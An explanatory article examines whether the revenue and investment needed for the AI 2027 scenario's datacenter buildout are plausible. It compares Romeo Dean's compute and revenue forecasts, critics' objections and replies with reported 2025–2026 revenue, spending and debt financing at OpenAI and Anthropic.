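# The financing and revenue objection to AI 2027's datacenter buildout

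## What AI 2027 assumes about chips, spending and revenue

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, published it in April 2025 with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. People who raise the financing and revenue objection doubt that anyone will pay for the computers the scenario needs, or that the company at its centre could spare enough of them for research.

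AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever real company leads the field. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. During 2026 OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research. By March 2027 it has an AI that programs better than the best human engineer. By August it has one that does AI research better than any human, and by December it has a superintelligence.

Compute, the processing power of AI chips, limits how fast AI improves in AI 2027, so the scenario's dates would come later if OpenBrain had fewer chips. OpenBrain needs chips to train its models, to run them as researchers, and to carry out those researchers' experiments. In June 2027 it uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25% for experiments. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model, thinking at about 50 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that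 this workforce makes algorithms improve only about 50 times faster, because there is too little compute for experiments.

### Three terms

AI 2027 measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024, so a newer chip with two and a half times that performance counts as 2.5 H100e. The research group Epoch AI uses the same unit in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so the scenario is fairly easy to compare with estimates of real companies' compute.

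Capital expenditure is money spent up front on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. For AI datacenters, it far exceeds running costs. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Annualized revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than calendar-year revenue, so comparisons are misleading when one forecast uses annualized revenue and another uses calendar-year revenue.

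### From world chip production to one company's share

The figures come from a supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects the world's stock of AI chips and then estimates the leading company's share. It projects that the stock will grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or by a factor of about 2.25 each year. This assumes that each year chips become 1.35 times as efficient and factories produce 1.65 times as many of them.

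Efficiency here means performance per unit of chip area. Dean took the 1.35 from a historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. The Rubin chip he expected companies to use widely in 2027 has six times the performance of an H100 but is about 2.4 times as large, so its efficiency is 2.5 times as high, which works out to growth of 1.35 times a year over three years.

Dean found that chip production was limited by advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. He ruled out a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028 because AI chips had taken at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. Suppliers had reportedly expanded packaging and memory capacity about 2.5 times in 2024, but planned to expand it only about 1.6 times a year after that. Dean guessed that they would exceed those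 plans and double raw capacity each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make.

Money matters more in the next step of the forecast, which moves from chip production to how the chips are divided among companies. OpenAI, Dean's model for the leading company, ended 2024 with the use of about 460,000 H100e, roughly 5% of the world's stock. He projected that the leader would have 15–20% by the end of 2027, or 15 to 20 million H100e. In this projection, the leader's share grows 1.5 times a year and the world's stock grows 2.25 times a year, so the leader's compute grows about 3.4 times a year, or about fortyfold over three years.

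In Dean's projection the leader's main rivals also gain share, so the chips have to come from several other places. Ordinary business users of cloud computing in the rest of the United States fall from 23% of world compute to 11%, and those in the rest of the world fall from 18% to 11%. Google and Meta free up a similar amount for their own AI developers by taking chips from other work, mostly recommendation algorithms. Advanced AI had about 30% of their fleets in 2024, and Dean expected it to have 90% of Google's and 80% of Meta's by 2027. Microsoft and Amazon build datacenters for OpenAI and Anthropic, and from late 2026 the leader also builds its own, spending about $90 billion to acquire around 6% of the world's AI compute. Dean thought this was affordable because he expected AI developers with sales in the tens of billions of dollars to drive the whole buildout.

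The direction of the share assumption looks reasonable. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, though all the leading American developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI compute. Dean assumed that the same group's share would rise from about 21% at the end of 2024 to about 65% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI also pointed out that once the top developers hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production.

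### Costs and revenue

Dean estimated the leading company's compute spending from the same growth rate. If compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and each dollar buys 1.4 to 1.5 times as much of it as the year before, spending has to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year. He started from a press report that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024.

The revenue projection rests on less evidence. OpenAI's sales rose from $1 billion in 2023 to around $4 billion in 2024, and Dean assumed that growth would slow slightly, with revenue multiplying by 3.5, then 3.2, then 3.1. He expected the growth to be sustained by AI agents that companies could hire like remote workers, and cited a report by the forecasting company FutureSearch on how annualized revenue might reach $100 billion by mid-2027.

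These are Dean's projections, with his estimates for 2024:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute, end of year (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| World spending on AI datacenters | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Leading company's revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Leading company's compute cost | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |

In AI 2027, the leading company's revenue overtakes its compute cost in 2026. From then on, sales cover the cost of compute, leaving $5 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 for salaries and all other expenses. This is why so much of the argument depends on revenue. If Dean had projected half as much revenue for 2027, the company would have been $30 billion short on compute alone.

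The margin is also less certain than it looks in the table. Elsewhere in the forecast, Dean puts quarterly compute spending for 2027 at $20 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion. The total, $120 billion, would halve the surplus. The same passage has lower figures than the table for the two previous years, $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026, and Dean does not reconcile them. His revenue figures are inconsistent too. He has the leader at an annualized $50 billion by the end of 2026, but a company that took in $45 billion over that year while tripling its sales annually would finish it at about $75 billion. These inconsistencies don't invalidate the forecast, but they mean that differences of about 20% between it and real events carry little information.

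The *AI 2027* scenario itself repeats the 2026 figures of $45 billion in revenue and $40 billion in compute costs. In one footnote, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion during 2025. In another, its datacenter network late that year amounts to 2.5 million H100e, with $100 billion spent so far. The summary panel for the end of 2026 lists capital expenditure of $200 billion for OpenBrain and $1 trillion worldwide.

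Kokotajlo and colleagues define those last two numbers as the cost of ownership of all the compute in use at the time, so they measure an accumulated stock, whereas the $1 trillion in Dean's table is spending in 2027 alone.

For 2027, the scenario's text gives OpenBrain's share of world compute (20% by August) but no comparable capital figure. In *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a critic who posts as Randaly (2025) put the implied total at $400 billion without showing the calculation. The number seems about right, since Dean expected the leading company to draw around 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and ten one-gigawatt sites would cost $380 billion at Epoch AI's price.

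The difference between $400 billion up front and $100 billion a year matters for the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so they pay the yearly cost. But the hardware's owners, or their lenders, have to put up several years' worth of that cost before the chips earn anything. An AI company could cover its compute costs every year, as Dean projected, and the buildout would still need a great deal of outside financing.

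### How firmly the authors hold these figures

Dean gave each part of the forecast a status label. He called the parts on chip production and the distribution of chips among companies "uncertain but informed", and the division of the leading company's compute between training, research and customers "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also labelled the part on costs and revenue "uncertain but informed". Critics tend to overlook the qualification in his summary that everything after the distribution section, including costs and revenue, is far more conditional on the rapid progress in AI capabilities that the scenario depicts.

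The $140 billion is therefore only an estimate of what the leading company might earn in 2027 if its AIs had become that good. Someone who doubts the capabilities should expect less revenue, even if they accept Dean's arithmetic. AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends through the end of 2026, and it calls that part of the forecast substantially more grounded than what follows.

A modal forecast gives the most likely date for an event, while a median forecast gives the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 40% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way because an event can happen decades after the most likely date but only a few years before it.

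*AI 2027* is a modal forecast. At publication, its authors' medians for an AI that matches the best human programmers, faster and more cheaply, ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their modes from 2027 to 2028. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website to make this clearer. In a reply to Randaly, one of the authors explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. When he moved his median to a later year, the team kept the date, partly because changing it would have taken a lot of work. Every author still gave at least a 20% chance that such an AI would arrive by 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%.

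The difference of a year or two between AI 2027's modal and median forecasts matters here because the cost of compute keeps growing. If the leading company's compute cost kept rising 2.5-fold each year, the $100 billion of 2027 would become $250 billion in 2028 and more than $600 billion in 2029. The real increase would probably be smaller, as Dean expected wafer supply to slow chip production after 2027. Even so, under the median forecasts, the funding would have to last longer than it does in the scenario. Randaly argued that a forecast of this kind is extremely sensitive to how much more scaling the technology needs, because spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long.

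### The objection as three claims

Critics often combine three separate complaints about money, and each could be right even if the other two are wrong.

- Revenue will fall short. The leading company will not earn anything like $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, so it will not be able to pay for its compute out of sales.
- Investors will not cover the gap. Shareholders, lenders and cloud companies will refuse to put up hundreds of billions of dollars before profits arrive. A revenue shortfall stops the buildout only if this is also true, since a company with willing backers can run at a loss for years.
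- Serving customers will starve research. Chips that answer customers' requests cannot run experiments at the same time, and Dean has the customers' portion of the leading company's compute shrinking while its revenue grows 35-fold. This problem would remain if the money came in as planned, and strong sales could make it worse.

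## Whether revenue could grow fast enough

Dean based his 2027 revenue figure of $140 billion on OpenAI's growth between 2023 and 2024 and on the report by FutureSearch, which also co-wrote parts of AI 2027.

A commenter objected that the growth trend rests on two data points, both from OpenAI. A defender of the forecast replied that Epoch AI had several revenue figures for each year, but agreed that they went back only about two years. More figures from the same two years don't show how long such growth can last, and the projection is very sensitive to that. If Dean had multiplied revenue by 2.5 in 2026 and by 2 in 2027, instead of by just over 3 in both years, he would have projected $70 billion for 2027, half his actual figure.

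### A sketch of a $100 billion business

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* lays out how OpenAI could go from about $7 billion in annualized revenue in early 2025 to about $100 billion by June 2027. Consumer subscriptions would grow from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion, and AI assistants for businesses from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion. Another $62.6 billion would come from agents, AI systems that do all or most of a job with little supervision. OpenAI was selling only about $0.5 billion of those, so agent sales had to grow 125-fold. (The three lines add up to $94.5 billion, although FutureSearch gives the total as $99 billion.)

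FutureSearch had five kinds of agent in mind: personal assistants, customer service representatives, analysts and other knowledge workers, software engineers, and researchers. It reasoned that employers would pay a significant fraction of a salary for an agent that replaced a full-time worker. Revenue of $62.6 billion a year would require about 2.6 million agents at $2,000 a month, or 26 million at $200 a month. The $0.5 billion of early 2025 is equivalent to only about 200,000 agents at $200 a month.

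FutureSearch's analysis is fairly weak evidence for Dean's projection, because it started from $100 billion in annual revenue and worked out what reaching it would require. It concluded that OpenAI could get there only if agents supplied two thirds of its revenue within about two years. It also noted that the record time for a company to go from no revenue to $100 billion a year had been falling by 40% per decade. That trend makes a new record likely at some point, but it doesn't make one likely by mid-2027 in particular.

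### Randaly's objections and the authors' reply

In *Comments on “AI 2027”*, Randaly called the $140 billion implausible. OpenAI expected to pass $125 billion only in 2029. FutureSearch had also estimated that 27 million people were paying for ChatGPT in April 2025, when the real figure was 20 million. Its estimate relied on a rise in unpaid users between December 2024 and February 2025, but web traffic had since declined.

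Randaly thought AI 2027's forecast of revenue from agents assumed a near-monopoly like the one OpenAI had in consumer subscriptions. In Randaly's view, businesses buy differently from consumers, and OpenAI had no significant technical advantage that would win their business. Randaly also doubted that developers could make autonomous agents follow instructions well enough for a company to earn most of its revenue from them.

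A user named romeo, presumably Dean, replied for the authors. He wrote that $140 billion might even be conservative given the capabilities in the scenario. If agents were as reliable as the scenario describes, he could easily imagine a business the size of Microsoft's office software division quickly growing up around them. He agreed that $140 billion was not a good median forecast for someone who did not assume those capabilities.

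He also pointed out that OpenBrain's revenue is roughly the highest among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, which is usually higher than a forecast for any one company. If each of four companies had an independent one-in-five chance of reaching some level of revenue, at least one would reach it 59% of the time. The companies' revenues are linked, so the real effect could be smaller. He thought OpenBrain would not need a monopoly, because it could turn its technical lead into a large market share.

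Randaly answered that the objection already assumed the capabilities, and that the disagreement was about how quickly capabilities turn into sales. Drawing on some online research and peripheral involvement in two such sales, Randaly argued that software contracts worth at least six figures often take longer to close than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. The people who choose software for a large company often can't judge it well and won't use it themselves, so a better product may not win quickly. FutureSearch had compared OpenAI with Google, Facebook and TikTok, but their products are free and aimed at consumers.

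The conditional reply does address OpenAI's own forecast, since OpenAI was presumably not planning its budget around superhuman AI researchers in 2027. But the reply then depends on the capability forecast, which creates a circular problem. The company needs chips to develop the capabilities, revenue to pay for the chips, and the capabilities to earn the revenue. The reply also doesn't resolve the dispute about slow sales, because Randaly had accepted the condition.

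Sales in 2025 and 2026 are a better test, because they depend much less on the scenario's more speculative claims about 2027.

### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for the scenario's first year. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Progress across all the quantitative measures was slower, at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

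Revenue therefore ran slightly ahead of the scenario in a year when capabilities fell behind it, which is the opposite of what Randaly's argument would suggest. This also doesn't quite fit romeo's defence, because he had made the revenue conditional on capabilities that had not all arrived. AI 2027's revenue forecast was not unusually optimistic, either. In a separate survey of predictions for 2025, forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

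Anthropic then grew much faster than the scenario's leading company. Its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put it at more than $65 billion by the end of July. The latest figure is about $81 billion, from a company filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is $55 billion, so Anthropic reached that level at least five months early. It also passed the roughly $75 billion that Dean's calendar-year projections imply.

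OpenAI's revenue grew less evenly. According to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*, its annualized revenue stayed near $25 billion from February through the spring, then passed $40 billion in August. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for.

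Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), if a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross accounting. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps, which is called net accounting. This difference in method may also explain why Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported OpenAI's annual recurring revenue as nearly $70 billion in late September, when the *Financial Times* put it near $50 billion on OpenAI's net basis.

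Dean extrapolated from OpenAI's sales, so net revenue is probably the fairer comparison. As an illustration, if half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud providers and they kept 30% of those sales, its annualized revenue would fall from $81 billion to about $69 billion. To bring it below $55 billion, the providers would have to keep almost a third of all Anthropic's sales, including its direct sales.

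Calendar-year revenue is closer to the forecast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), so it needed another $11.8 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the $45 billion Dean projected for the year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At October's rate, revenue for the year would be about $53 billion before the illustrative deduction for cloud providers and $45 billion after it, almost exactly Dean's figure.

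OpenAI will fall short of that figure. It booked $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, $10 billion in the third. Even if it booked $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, matching the $50 billion annualized rate, its revenue for the year would be only about $35 billion. The annualized figure may also be too high, because OpenAI calculates it by adding a projection of customers' usage over the coming year to its subscription income. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion.

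| | AI 2027 | Anthropic (gross) | OpenAI (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized, end of 2025 | $18B | $9B | $20B |
| Annualized, late 2026 | $55B (end of year) | $81B (end of October) | $50B (end of November) |
| Calendar 2026 | $45B (full year) | $33.2B (nine months) | $22.4B (nine months) |

Romeo's point about the maximum turned out to matter a great deal, because someone who had followed only OpenAI would conclude that the scenario was somewhat too optimistic about 2026. But AI 2027 requires the same company to have both the money and the chips, and the company with the most revenue may not want the most chips. In late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest datacenter.

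The market was big enough for two companies to reach tens of billions of dollars each in revenue, and neither needed a near-monopoly. In June 2026, roughly 41% of firms were paying Anthropic and 39.5% were paying OpenAI, according to an index by the payments company Ramp that FutureSearch cites. No company had the long technical lead that romeo had suggested as an alternative to a monopoly. AI Futures Project put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

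Large customers also moved faster than Randaly expected. OpenAI's enterprise sales more than doubled between July and late September 2026, according to Mills. One likely reason is that many businesses pay for AI by usage, so an existing customer can spend far more without negotiating a new contract. Insiders blamed OpenAI's autumn stall on the disappointing debut of its GPT-6.2 model. If they are right, sales respond to model quality within a few months, and a leading company can lose its growth just as quickly. That would support the link romeo drew between capabilities and revenue.

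Competition also affects prices. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. OpenAI was charging $5 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process) for GPT-5.6, half the price of Anthropic's Fable 5. A company with OpenBrain's lead would have less reason to cut prices, so a close race probably yields less revenue for a given level of capability.

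### What $140 billion in 2027 would take

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, pointed out that the third quarter was also the first in which the company added less revenue than in the quarter before. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, described a one-month surge in October, but also a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply.

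At October's rate, Anthropic brings in about $20 billion a quarter. To reach $140 billion in 2027, its revenue would have to grow from that level by about 23% every quarter. Growth of 10% a quarter would bring in about $103 billion, and no growth would bring in $81 billion. Annualized revenue rose by at most 25% between the end of July and the end of October, which is about the required pace and leaves little room to slow down. These figures are gross, and reaching $140 billion net would take faster growth.

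In mid-November, FutureSearch forecast that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $95 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% range of $64 billion to $145 billion. For a steadily growing company, annualized revenue at mid-year is close to the calendar-year total, so the forecast implies only slightly more than a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI matches Dean's $140 billion. Even that may be too high, because OpenAI's internal target for mid-2027 is $62 billion and FutureSearch published its forecast before the news that sales had stayed flat through November. The forecast has also followed recent results closely, rising from $42 billion in June to $92 billion in October.

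Investors seem to expect less growth than AI 2027 projected. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. For 2026, the scenario has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion on annualized revenue of $55 billion, or about 45 times its sales. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, about 19 times its sales. The shares opened 34% higher the next day, which raised the multiple to about 25. Investors still valued Anthropic at less than the scenario's leading company, even though Anthropic had more revenue.

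## Whether investors would pay before profits arrive

Even if AI companies eventually earn what Dean projected, the datacenters that serve customers in 2027 need funding in 2025 and 2026, when sales are much smaller. So the buildout depends on what investors expect, and they could stop paying even while sales grow quickly.

### Three arguments that the money would run out

DAL argued in *Finance and AI Timelines* (2025) that market prices in April 2025 implied a much tamer future than the one in AI 2027. DAL took Nvidia's $2.5 trillion valuation as a bet that AI would sustain demand for the company's chips but would not learn to design chips itself, an ability that would make Nvidia worthless.

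DAL interpreted AI companies' valuations in the same way. OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a startup that promises to sell nothing until it builds superintelligence, $32 billion. DAL argued that if all three had a similar chance of building superintelligence, at most $32 billion of OpenAI's valuation, or about 12%, reflected that chance, and the rest had to reflect its prospects as an ordinary consumer business.

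DAL concluded that investors would demand profits in the next recession or bear market. Companies would then move staff and money from AI research to products such as customer service agents. In its alternative forecast, DAL expected this to happen within 12 to 18 months. Sales might eventually pay for the datacenters needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can), but that would take much longer.

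Randaly was more concerned with the size of the sums. OpenAI spent about $4 billion on research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI had found that training costs were growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a single company would spend $27 billion in 2026, $70 billion in 2027 and $183 billion in 2028. By comparison, global venture capital funding for enterprise software totaled $155 billion in 2024.

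Randaly didn't expect sales to replace investors' money. In 2024, running models for customers, hosting, marketing and non-research salaries took about 75% of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft was entitled to another 20%. If those shares stayed the same, revenue of $140 billion would leave only $7 billion for research. Randaly therefore expected research spending to fall by a factor of ten or more in an "AI winter". If AGI needed one more year of growth than investors would fund, it might arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2028.

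A third critic, SE Gyges, focused on OpenAI's survival. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was trying to raise $40 billion, enough to cover five years of losses at the 2025 rate. SE Gyges thought that competition would stop OpenAI from raising prices and that cutting research would make it fall behind, so its strategy made sense only if future AI earned far more than anything it was selling. AI 2027 describes such a future, and SE Gyges concluded that the scenario was in effect OpenAI's pitch to investors, though probably not a deliberate one.

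OpenAI needs the story to be true, but that isn't evidence that it is false. The scenario's leading company doesn't have to be OpenAI. But a failure at OpenAI would hurt other companies, as Edwards (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*.

### The replies

DAL's inference from prices is fairly weak. Superintelligence might be worth tens of trillions of dollars, and $32 billion is 0.3% of $10 trillion, so the price could reflect a small chance of a very large payoff. It could also reflect doubt that shareholders would keep the profits. One of DAL's readers added that Google had recently become a leader in AI while making large profits from its other businesses. If venture funding ran out, AI development could continue inside companies like Google, or with money from governments that feared losing a race.

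Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied to Randaly that he was very sceptical of such a steep drop-off. If AGI was close in 2027, he expected revenue to rise and investment to continue, even if it grew more slowly.

Randaly answered that investors care about growth only as a route to profit. Venture capitalists will fund an unprofitable software company because it usually becomes profitable once it is big enough, but they had never invested sums this large. Getting close to AGI without profits would not attract more investment. OpenAI would also have to raise its 2028 funding during 2027, based on financial results at least a quarter old.

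Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that if progress slowed, AI companies could cut their research spending, which is the main reason they lose money. If every company had to cut, none would fall behind. They could also lease out spare datacenters. An owner is better off renting out a finished datacenter at any price above its running costs than leaving it idle, so Nesov thought rental prices could fall to perhaps 20–30% of the level that repays construction before sites shut down.

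Epoch AI's cost figures for a one-gigawatt site suggest an even lower floor. Spreading the $38 billion construction cost over five years and adding $0.9 billion a year for operation gives a break-even rent of $8.5 billion a year, before interest. Rent at about 11% of that level would cover the site's running costs.

Randaly objected that cheap rent helps only tenants. Chips wear out or become obsolete, and an owner whose income doesn't cover this depreciation can't buy replacements. If rents fell three- to fivefold, the buildout would not have paid for itself, and chip development would stall because nobody was buying. Debt would make this worse, since OpenAI's Stargate datacenter project planned to borrow $50 billion, and interest at 10% would cost $5 billion a year. Nesov guessed that Stargate was a separate company partly so that OpenAI could abandon it.

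Nesov is probably right that AI companies could survive a slowdown. But AI 2027's forecast depends on compute continuing to grow fast, and as Randaly pointed out, a company that survives by cutting research is no longer following that forecast.

The delay to the mid-2030s is harder to defend. In Dean's forecast, 100 million H100e exist at the end of 2027, and factories produced 60 million of them that year. If factories only repeated that output in 2028, the world's stock would still grow by up to 60%. A delay of most of a decade therefore probably requires spending to collapse, not just stop growing.

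### Spending in 2026

Randaly wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never again raise as much as it had in early 2025, partly because its main backer, the Japanese investor SoftBank, was "essentially out of money". According to *The OpenAI Bubble*, a newsletter article hostile to the company, OpenAI's latest funding round was for $122 billion, of which it had received at least $50 billion, including $20 billion from SoftBank.

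Venture funding also turned out to be a poor measure of how much investors would pay. Bazilian (2026) described in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* how AI financing had spread from a concentrated group of venture investors to many kinds of assets. Lenders have far more money than venture capitalists, and they need a company only to keep making its debt payments, not to grow a hundredfold.

DAL's forecast did not come true within the 12 to 18 months it gave, either. AI companies worked hard on products, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes explosive demand for models that write code and act as agents. An AI researcher needs the same skills, so companies had less need to choose between products and research than DAL supposed.

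OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Dean had projected $40 billion for the leading company. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, the amount Dean had projected. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's 2026 sales exceed its compute spending by $5 billion, but OpenAI's revenue of perhaps $35 billion would fall about $15 billion short of its compute spending, even before salaries. Investors have already funded more of OpenAI's spending than Dean's forecast required.

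Anthropic's finances look more like Dean's projection. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was between $11 billion and $12 billion. That is also evidence against Randaly's view that serving customers would use up nearly all of an AI company's income.

Dean projected $600 billion of worldwide spending on AI datacenters in 2026. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts that year's capital expenditure by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet at more than $800 billion. That figure covers only five companies but includes some spending unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs, whose definition is probably closest to Dean's, forecast worldwide AI investment of 0.9% of global GDP, or about $1.1 trillion if global GDP is $120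 trillion.

Spending is at least a third above the forecast on either measure, and on Goldman's it has reached the level Dean expected for 2027. Some of the excess may reflect higher prices. But Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, compared with Dean's forecast of 18 million, so investors' money seems to have bought at least the expected number of chips.

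### How Anthropic borrowed ahead of its revenue

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's datacenters. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders agreed to much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales rose sharply, so this is a good test of whether investors will pay before profits arrive.

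The larger part, $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo lend the money to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. The racks are collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much for equipment that hasn't been delivered.

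The debt has three layers, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6B | 1 point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24B | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5B | 8.5% | last | no |

Broadcom, which supplies TPUs with Google, provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then makes up any remaining shortfall on A1 and A2, reportedly up to $29 billion. It puts up no cash unless Anthropic defaults. A2 pays 2.75 percentage points less than B, partly because of the backstop and partly because A2 lenders get their money back first, so the backstop is worth at most 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on A2.

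Another $15.2 billion pays for five datacenters with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows money to put up the buildings and rents them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which rents capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Epoch AI suggests the rate is still high because construction could run late and Google's support is limited.

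Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of leading companies' compute in the near term. Anthropic's case supports this well. The company only had to promise rent rather than raise $50 billion itself, and large institutions lent against that promise when the company was small.

However, the commitment was large relative to Anthropic's revenue at the time. If the TPU lease payments cover the whole debt over five years at an average of 6% interest, Anthropic owes about $8 billion a year. That was around 90% of its annualized revenue when it announced the programme, and is about 10% now. Anthropic could afford the deal because its sales grew ninefold. If sales had stalled, it would have been in roughly the position Randaly described, owing fixed payments on hardware without enough demand to use it.

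Lenders also trusted Broadcom more than they trusted Anthropic, and provided only 13% of the TPU debt without a backstop. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If the same share of that debt were backstopped, the guarantees could approach $600 billion, less whatever the AI companies had repaid by then. It isn't clear that lenders would trust guarantees of that size from suppliers.

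### Signs of strain

The biggest technology companies are running short of spare cash. Van Nieuwerburgh found that capital expenditure at five of them would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Their capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. These companies used to pay for datacenters out of profits, so outside investors had little influence over that spending. The companies now increasingly depend on leases, joint ventures and private lenders.

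Van Nieuwerburgh thinks such arrangements move risk around without removing it. A technology company's accounts can show little debt while the separate companies that own its datacenters borrow heavily. Many of the loans depend on the same few tenants, and on chips that may lose their value before the debt matures. Google is one of the five companies and also guarantees Fluidstack's rent, so a bad year for AI could reduce its income just as lenders called on its guarantees.

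Early in the year, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, called the risks to financial stability moderate, but warned that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. By September, buyers of highly rated bonds were wary of debt from AI-related companies but eager for debt from banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

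The clearest case is Oracle, which rents datacenters to OpenAI. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that on December 4, 2026, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost a record 3.85% of the insured sum per year. Assuming lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies roughly a 6% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for taking on the risk. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, about the same as the unprotected tranche of Anthropic's debt.

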